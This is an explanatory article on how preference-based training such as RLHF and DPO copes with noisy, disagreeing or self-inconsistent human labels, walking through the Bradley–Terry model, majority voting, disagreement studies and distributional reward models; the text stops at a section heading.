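# Learning from noisy or inconsistent human preference feedback

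## How machines learn from comparisons, and what makes a label noisy

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what people want from their judgments of which of two things is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape the behaviour of chatbots and, in research, robots. A person, called the annotator, compares two answers to the same question, or two short clips of a robot moving, and picks the one they think is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

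Labels can be noisy in several ways. Two annotators can choose differently between the same pair of answers, and one annotator can choose differently on different days. Anyone can misread a text or press the wrong key. The learner receives the labels without the reasons behind them. These judgments have no answer key, so we have to define what counts as an error before asking how much damage errors do.

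RLHF is now one part of a language model's later training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three methods: teaching the model from examples to follow instructions, tuning it to people's preferences, and rewarding it on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Preference labels are used mainly in the second method, for matters of style and judgment that are hard to write down as a rule.

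### Why comparisons and not scores

Annotators use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 out of 10 can be another's 5, even though a score seems to carry more information than a choice between two options. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially with simulated robots. When a program supplied either comparisons or the true numerical totals for the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard for a model to fit. On Atari video games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

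To make a comparison, a person also only has to recognize the better option. Few people could program a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts comes closer to one. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to train a simulated robot to perform backflips and land upright. Lambert similarly argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

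A label shows only that an annotator preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong. It also doesn't show how strong the preference was, so an annotator who finds A much better than B gives the same label as one who finds it barely better. Some interfaces do ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an early one from Anthropic with an eight-point scale, though the developers still reduced its results to a two-way choice before training.

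### One label's path through training

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* includes two summaries of a post by a Reddit user who wrote that he was 28 and athletic, wanted to take up gymnastics, and wondered whether it was too late to start. In summary A, he wants to do gymnastics but is 28, and asks whether it is too late for him to be a "gymnaste". In summary B, he would like to try gymnastics for the first time, and asks whether it is too late given that he lives in San Jose. If an annotator reads the post and both summaries and picks A, the resulting record contains the post, the two summaries and the choice.

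Developers use that record to train a reward model, which takes in a post and a summary and returns a single number as a score. They usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces the score. Training on the label pushes A's score up relative to B's. One label moves the scores very little, but training on thousands, spread over many posts, produces a model that can score summaries no annotator has seen.

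The last step trains the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do. Here, the policy is the language model that writes the summaries. It produces a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since the reward model has only learned from a narrow range of text. OpenAI found that pushing too hard for a high score eventually made the summaries worse. An annotator's choice, whether correct or mistaken, therefore affects the finished system indirectly, through a small influence on the reward model's scores.

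Robots learn this way too. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the annotator watched two segments of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and typically answered in three to five seconds. The annotator could say that the first was better, that the second was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. An "equal" counted as half a vote for each segment, and the researchers left out the incomparable pairs. A segment's score was the sum of the rewards at each moment. Acting, judging and fitting ran at the same time, so new labels kept arriving for the robot's latest behaviour.

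OpenAI used a quicker way of collecting labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. Nine answers yield 36 labels, but these are far from independent. An annotator who mistakenly ranks the worst of the nine first creates eight wrong labels.

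Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Under the usual training objective, each reward function has one best policy, and a formula connects the two. Rearranged, the formula gives an answer's reward in terms of how much likelier the policy makes that answer than the starting model does, plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels when they are compared. Each label can therefore be used to train the policy directly, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

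### From a score gap to a probability

Both routes normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. In its original form every item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, and adding a parameter β, gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

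The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the probability. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, call β the "rationality" parameter, which measures how closely an annotator's choices follow the score gap between two options. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the higher-scoring option wins almost every time. They let β differ between annotators and between pairs, to represent skill. If everyone shares one value, developers can set it to 1 without limiting what the model can predict, because the label probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap. For example, a gap of 1 with β = 1 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 0.5 with β = 2.

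The symbol β is easy to misread because its meaning varies between papers. In DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the score gap by β, so a larger value means noisier labels.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a single label it is

loss = −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))),

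and training lowers the average over all labels. The loss is small when the reward model already gave the chosen answer a good chance of winning and large when it did not. With β = 1 and A one point ahead, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31.

### Twenty-seven labels in a hundred

With a gap of 1 and β = 1, the probability of choosing A is σ(1), or 73%. About 27 out of 100 labels will therefore favor B, even if no labeler makes a mistake.

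The 27 labels for B help determine the size of the gap. When the fitted gap is 1, each label for A pushes it wider with a force of 0.27, and each label for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. The 73 labels for A and the 27 for B then cancel, so the gap settles at 1. If a developer deleted the 27 as errors, every remaining label would favor A, and the loss would keep falling as the gap widened without limit. The data would then show that A was better but not by how much.

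The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for chance, and researchers disagree about whether that chance counts as noise. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) treat a clean label as a random draw from the Bradley–Terry model, which becomes noisy only when something reverses the draw. By that definition, all 27 labels are clean. Aouad and colleagues instead count the Bradley–Terry chance as noise. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators, and in their noiseless setting the answer it scored higher always won. For their noisy-label experiments, they drew the labels from the formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) leans toward this second definition. It treats σ as the probability that the annotator gets the order right, which implies that people mislabel close pairs most often.

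The choice of convention greatly changes the noise rate. Suppose that at a gap of 1, A wins 73% of draws, and one draw in ten is then reversed. A receives 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 68% of the labels. For the same data, Luo and colleagues would put the noise at 10%, and Aouad and colleagues would put it at 32%. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret its noise rate.

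The labels on one pair can't show whether anything beyond Bradley–Terry chance is at work, since a 68–32 split could come from a gap of 0.78 with no reversals or from a larger gap with some. Lopsided pairs are better evidence. At a gap of 10, the formula predicts about one contrary label in 22,000, and people make mistakes more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which means at least 5% of labels should be contrary however large the gap. The 10% was a modelling assumption, though early experiments had suggested that such adjustments helped. *PreferenceNet* (2021), a paper on auction design, provides more direct evidence. It asked survey participants to apply a simple definition of fairness, and they still made some errors far from the borderline cases. These look like real mistakes, because a stated rule leaves little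 room for taste.

Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how reliably anyone can tell whether a particular label has been reversed. If reversed and clean labels are equally common, and someone knows the true gap but has only one label, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^gap). That is under 1% at a gap of 5, but 27% at a gap of 1.

### One pair, three annotators

It helps to define noise in terms of the annotator instead of the formula. An annotator's latent preference is the one they would report if they were careful and fully informed. Researchers can only infer this preference, not observe it. Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the latent preference, and the flip rate, ε, is the probability that the recorded label reverses that preference.

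Under these definitions, all 27 labels could be noise, or none of them could be. Suppose a hundred people each judge the pair once and 27 choose B. If everyone's choice matches what they would prefer on reflection, the flip rate is zero. The flip rate is 27% if the labels instead come from one person who judges the pair a hundred times and picks B 27 times, but would always choose A on reflection. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probability in both cases.

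Suppose three imaginary annotators judge the two gymnastics summaries. Ana reads everything and prefers A because the man's question depends on his age. Ben reads just as carefully and prefers B. He likes that B mentions this would be a first attempt, and the misspelling in A bothers him more than B's odd remark about San Jose. Chloe would prefer A if she read carefully, but she skims, misses the San Jose remark, and picks B because it looks tidier.

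| Annotator | Latent preference | Recorded label | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | none |
| Ben | B | B | none |
| Chloe | A | B | a flip |

Disagreement means that different annotators give opposite labels to the same pair, whether or not anyone has erred. Ana and Ben disagree although neither label is noisy, and Ben and Chloe agree only because Chloe's label is a flip. If Chloe had read carefully, she would have agreed with Ana instead of Ben. Either way, one of the three possible pairings of annotators agrees, so her slip leaves the agreement rate unchanged even though it turns a majority for A into a majority for B.

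An agreement rate is a poor estimate of the flip rate, and it also differs from the Bradley–Terry probability. Two annotators who each independently choose A with probability 0.73 agree only 61% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of them misjudged anything.

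Self-inconsistency is one annotator giving conflicting judgments of the same or equivalent material. Chloe sees the pair again the next day, with the summaries in the other order, and this time she notices San Jose and picks A. If her latent preference has not changed, one of her two labels must be a flip, but we cannot tell which from the labels alone. Consistent labels can also be wrong. If she had skimmed on both days, she would have made the same mistake twice. Conflicts can also span several pairs, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

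Some evidence suggests that a considered judgment differs from a first one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have revealed what each researcher really thought, but it may also have persuaded some of them to adopt another's view.

Even a noise-free label reflects only one annotator's view. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) notes that a model trained on its annotators' preferences need not match any broader group's preferences. The latent preference may also change. *Lecture 8*, from the course accompanying Lambert's book, lists preferences that drift during and after labelling and that depend on context and framing. If careful reflection would lead the same person to A under one wording of the instructions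 and to B under another, there is no single latent preference for a label to reverse, and the flip rate for that pair is undefined until someone specifies the wording.

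## When annotators disagree with one another

Developers usually handle disagreement by showing each pair to several annotators and keeping the majority's choice. For example, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each pair of AI-written research reports and used the majority's choice as the label. This makes sense if the outvoted annotators were wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists, among the assumptions built into RLHF, the idea that combining annotators' answers when they disagree recovers the true preference.

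### What a majority vote assumes

A majority vote removes errors when each pair has one right answer, each annotator is right more than half the time, and the annotators' errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose three annotators meet these conditions and are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five annotators, that rises to 83.7%, and with enough annotators the majority would almost always be right.

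If all three annotators get the same pairs wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time and the second and third labels add nothing. Real annotators probably fall in between. Suppose they are right 85% of the time on most pairs, but one pair in five contains a confident-sounding mistake that fools nine annotators in ten. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time on average. A majority of three is right 75.7% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 80%, because a large crowd is almost certain to get the misleading pairs wrong.

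Annotators can also be wrong more often than right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels on two robot-hand datasets with the reward programmed into the task, and found that 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted it. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes the labels less accurate. Pure guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so a rate of 60% suggests that people were judging the movements by something other than the programmed reward.

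The condition that each pair has one right answer matters most for language models. Suppose nobody makes a mistake and 30% of people prefer answer B. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority vote of three annotators picks A 78.4% of the time, so B's share of the labels falls from 30% to 21.6%, or to 16.3% with five annotators. Voting reduces a minority preference by as much as it reduces errors that occur at the same rate. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups and carried that bias into the trained models.

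### How often annotators agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's training annotators, who were screened with a test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so high agreement is weak evidence of skill.

Later figures vary widely, partly because researchers treat ties differently. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic way to generate preference data, had human annotators check 300 samples. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair.

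| Source | Who judged | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | OpenAI's annotators | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | training annotators; second group | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | mostly graduate students | 81% without ties; 63% with ties |
| *TaP* | human annotators | nearly 80% |
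| Jha, on MultiPref | two experts | 49.9% |

Even a comparison with researchers' choices can't show whether the dissenters were wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that a single annotator matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators matched it 77% of the time. The increase could mean that voting removes errors. If annotators are right 82% of the time and researchers 84%, with independent errors, the predicted figures are 72% and 78%, close to the reported ones. But the predictions would be the same if nobody erred and 18% of annotators and 16% of researchers simply preferred the other summary.

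If disagreement came mainly from close calls, it should fade as one answer becomes clearly better, but the evidence that it does is mixed. On MT-Bench, agreement between humans and GPT-4 rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two chatbots' win rates grew. Jha found no such trend in MultiPref, where expert and crowd verdicts differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51.4% of pairs from the least closely matched. The MT-Bench analysis left out ties and Jha's didn't, which may explain part of the difference. Both analyses also rely on gaps between models, and a better model can still give the worse answer to a particular question.

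Agreement within a group of annotators doesn't prove that their answer is right either. Jha picked out the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the experts preferred one response and the crowd workers preferred the other. The differences largely cancelled when Jha averaged over many pairs, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. With ten models, Jha estimated an 86% chance that at least one would change places. This cancelling helps a reward model less because it trains on the individual labels.

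### What they disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreements between annotators in two datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of answers and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. MultiPref's annotators compared the two answers directly and could call one slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

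A pair is "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first answer significantly better while another found the second significantly better.

They also measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

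To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt, with answers that fit different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
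| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken answers | 14% | 24% |

Many of the examples have no right answer. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server, and the other acted as one by printing a command prompt. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals appear so much more often in that dataset.

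Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, with over 75% of it influenced by things like length, complexity and vague prompts. That is good evidence against treating every dissenter as mistaken, but the percentages are rough because they come from small samples and the researchers' own reading of each pair. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6, so they often disagreed about the cause. A difference in length between two answers also doesn't prove that length decided anyone's choice.

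### Where "20–40% noisy" comes from

Papers on noisy labels often state that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. They usually cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), whose abstract gives that range for the share of "noisy" pairs. Gao et al. define noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts.

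Their table of noise rates has only one entry for human annotators, 19–37%, which they take from the MT-Bench study and attribute to crowd workers. But those annotators were mostly graduate students, and the study counts them as experts. It had no correct answers to check their choices against. The two numbers are 100% minus the agreement rates, 81% and 63%, so they measure how often two experts differed. The 37% includes cases where one picked a winner and the other called a tie. The other entries in the table are for labels from AI systems and reward models. For example, the 15–34% for AI labels on MT-Bench matches the rate at which GPT-4 differed from the human annotators.

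Even if every disagreement came from a mistake, the error rate would be lower than the disagreement rate, because one mistake is enough to make two annotators differ. If each annotator independently flips the correct label with probability ε, two annotators disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so a disagreement rate of 19% implies a flip rate of about 11%. The formula doesn't account for ties, so it can't be applied to the 37% figure. The true error rate could also be higher than 11%, because annotators who make the same mistake don't disagree.

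The figure spread quickly and influenced how people treated their data. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) stated that many studies had observed "preference noise" of 20–40%, citing Gao and colleagues among others. Its method discards the labels that fit the model worst, and it worked better in tests when it dropped 20% or 30% of the data. The paper attributed this to a typical noise rate of 20–30%, again citing Gao and colleagues, and recommended dropping 20%. If much of the supposed noise is really differences in taste, a developer who follows that advice may be deleting minority preferences.

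Newer papers still mix disagreement with error. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists annotator disagreement as a source of noise alongside labelling errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives noise ratios for several public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, which could be errors or unusual opinions.

### Disagreements that are mistakes

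Sometimes annotators disagree because one of them is wrong. A user in the HelpSteer2 dataset asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't solve the problem. An annotator who knows the mathematics will mark that answer down, while one who doesn't may be impressed by it. It would be a mistake to treat this as a difference in taste and count their votes equally.

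Zhang and colleagues found that errors played a part in 14% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 24% of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs they classified. That is about 5 or 6% of all pairs in each dataset. These figures leave out errors that every annotator missed, since those produce agreement, and may include cases where everyone saw the error but disagreed about how much it mattered.

People are sometimes willing to change their choices when they see another opinion. In the MT-Bench study, annotators saw GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had probably missed something, though others may just have deferred. People also change their minds unprompted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated their choice only 68% of the time after three days.

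Ideally, developers would remove mistakes and keep differences of opinion, but only some mistakes are easy to identify. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps cases where annotators agree on the better answer and rate the worse one differently, such as "normal" and "bad". This rule is safe but narrow, and it doesn't settle what to do when two careful people prefer opposite answers. Developers can also give more weight to annotators with a better record, which helps with the number theory question but not with the necklace.

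### Why reward models stay decisive

A majority vote gives a 2–1 split the same label as a 3–0 result, so a reward model can't learn the difference from majority labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the averaged HelpSteer2 scores. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they diverged. For the most divisive pairs, where each answer had annotators who significantly preferred it, the gap was 1.34, larger than for diverging pairs in general.

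A reward model trained on majority labels is also overconfident. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref with either majority labels or the actual vote shares, and tested them on a separate set of human preferences. They measured the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The model trained on vote shares scored 0.236, and the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295.

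Using all the votes helps, but a single score per answer still can't represent disagreement properly. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 2–1 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.69, and an even split to a gap of 0. Two nearly identical answers also get a gap of 0, so the scores don't separate a pair nobody feels strongly about from one where half the annotators love the first answer and half love the second.

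Zhang and colleagues found that training on every label left reward models about as decisive on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. This may be because a reward model learns general patterns. If annotators usually prefer longer answers, the model will favour a longer answer even on a question where they are split over length.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version from Zhang and colleagues, the model gives each answer an average score μ and a spread σ. The difference between the scores of A and B then follows a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

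σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ allows for people judging similar answers alike. The researchers divided this curve at fixed points. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators who will give that label, and training brings these shares closer to the real ones.

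For example, suppose two pairs of answers both have an average difference of zero. For a pair whose difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. For a pair with a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers.

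The researchers used AUROC to measure how well models could pick out the strongly diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small score gap as the sign of a divisive pair.

On MultiPref, the distributional model reached an AUROC of 0.615, against 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Both predicted which answer annotators preferred about 66% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a second kind of distributional model, which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648, against 0.489 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the labels, though its accuracy was about two points lower. Both distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16, but a model with an AUROC of 0.615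 still gets the order wrong almost four times in ten.

Zhang and colleagues also used the second model to check WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades chatbots' answers. They examined the 50 prompts that the second model rated most divisive. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused, and the grader preferred the complying answer every time. On six of the vague prompts, a chatbot asked for clarification, and its answer lost on five of them. A chatbot with a sensible policy of refusing or asking for clarification could therefore score poorly on prompts where people disagree.

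Choices between two answers alone cannot determine the spread, because, as Fang and colleagues show, doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The fixed cut-offs for ties and slight preferences solve this problem, since doubling would change the predicted number of ties. Fang and colleagues instead add two labels per answer, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the average and the spread.

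With these extra labels, a small model trained on MultiPref scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. But the labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may reflect what those models had already learned. On the separate set of human preferences, one of the new models scored 58.2% and the Bradley–Terry model 59.3%.

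A bell curve also has only one peak, while people's scores often fall into separate clusters, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found in HelpSteer2. The model in that paper can predict several peaks, and did so more often where annotators disagreed more. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a set of reward functions. If 30% of annotators prefer response B to response A, about 30% of the functions should score B higher. Each function leads to its own policy, so some policies reflect the minority's preference. The method doesn't need to know who gave which label.

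All of these methods depend on knowing how people split, and a few labels per pair estimate that split poorly. If the population divides 60–40, three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, which estimates each split much more precisely but requires about eight times as many labels as the usual three per pair.

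## When one annotator gives conflicting answers

A split vote among annotators shows what people want only if each vote reflects a real preference. Researchers who compare one annotator's two judgments of the same material often find that the judgments conflict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask why these conflicts occur before deciding how to combine votes.

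An annotator who gives conflicting answers may have no opinion, may have formed one on the spot, may have had trouble with the question or the rating tool, or may have a real preference that hasn't settled yet.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

The first two explanations come from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many of them apparently had no stable attitude to measure, and researchers call the answers such people give non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically. An annotator who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" out of 100 is in a similar position, because the form requires a number and hardly anyone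 has a reason to prefer 60 to 90.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant. Someone may choose A over B and then rate B higher. People also choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. A developer can still learn from a constructed preference which considerations the person gave weight to, but a different wording can bring different considerations to mind.

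The other two explanations are simpler. Ghafouri and colleagues call a judgment a "measurement artifact" when it results from a confusing task or careless reading, and they call a genuine preference "uncrystallized" when the annotator is still forming it.

An annotator with no opinion has no latent preference, so neither of two conflicting labels is a flipped version of a correct one, and more care would not produce a correct label. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop such labels or give them less weight. They would ask about constructed preferences more carefully. If the task caused the conflict, they would fix the question or screen the annotators. They would keep genuine preferences even when those preferences vary.

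### Finding repeats in existing data

In preference datasets, one person rarely judges the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that contain near-repeats. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100.

To find similar prompts, the researchers used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched. A similarity of 1 means the texts are identical. They required at least 0.9 for PRISM but only 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had judged the same prompt twice. They counted a matched pair as inconsistent if an annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it was roughly one standard deviation of the changes in annotators' scores.

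By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The typical annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM, higher than the overall rate, and on 36.7% in PluriHarms. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine and doesn't come from a few unreliable people.

Both totals include differences that may be reasonable. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two answers were not identical, so the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven prompt pairs. By that classification, the annotator correctly gave the more harmful prompt the higher score in 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies".

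The PRISM rate is also unstable. An appendix reports 55% at the same similarity threshold, but from a pool of 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The typical annotator's 56.4% fits the larger pool much better. That pool's size suggests that it matches prompts without regard to the answers. If so, many of its score differences are between good answers and bad ones. These figures show that annotators' scores vary a lot, but none of them is a usable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

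### Forty-four conflicts over identical text

The clearest conflicts in PRISM are the 44 cases in which an annotator gave different scores to the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers read each case and chose an explanation for it.

| Explanation | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
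| No opinion | 25 | 36.5 | 10, 50 and 100 for one reply to "Hello" |
| Opinion built on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Fault in the task or the reading | 4 | 31.0 | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the user's question |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

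In the Kanye West answer, the chatbot declined to take a side. An annotator could see that as balanced one day and evasive the next, which makes the second explanation plausible.

To classify each conflict, the researchers considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria supported different judgments, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the conflicts over subjective questions, contested values or writing tasks. They present this as evidence that the categories capture something real, but much of the pattern follows from their use of content type to assign the categories. They also acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very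 unstable constructed preference would look the same.

Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, the paper's main concern. The "Hello" annotator alone can account for three cases, since three scores make three pairs. The sample also contains only conflicts, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

Some of the conflicts may have simpler causes. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the annotator had no view or didn't move the slider. The researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the chatbot, but not the earlier conversation. One annotator gave 100 and 50 to the same "You're welcome" message, which might be reasonable if the advice before it was good in one conversation and poor in the other.

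### The same request in other words

PluriHarms allows a different test, because three of its seven prompt pairs make nearly the same request in different words. In one pair, both prompts ask how to raise a nuclear reactor's output by manipulating boron while bypassing its safety systems. The first is about overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, and the second is about manipulating "boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored the first 100 for harm and the second 0.

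Across the three pairs, 70.8% of annotators' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

| Subject of both prompts | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Bypassing reactor safety | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

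Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the app and reactor prompts. Their changes cancelled out on the app prompts, where the averages differed by about one point, but not on the reactor prompts, where the first wording scored about 15 points higher. A developer could remove the first kind of inconsistency by collecting more scores, but doing so would only give a more precise measurement of the second kind.

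One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but someone could reasonably argue that ignoring an alarm is better or worse than suppressing a shutdown mechanism. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more typical. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, two (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points when the wording changed.

### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm differently?

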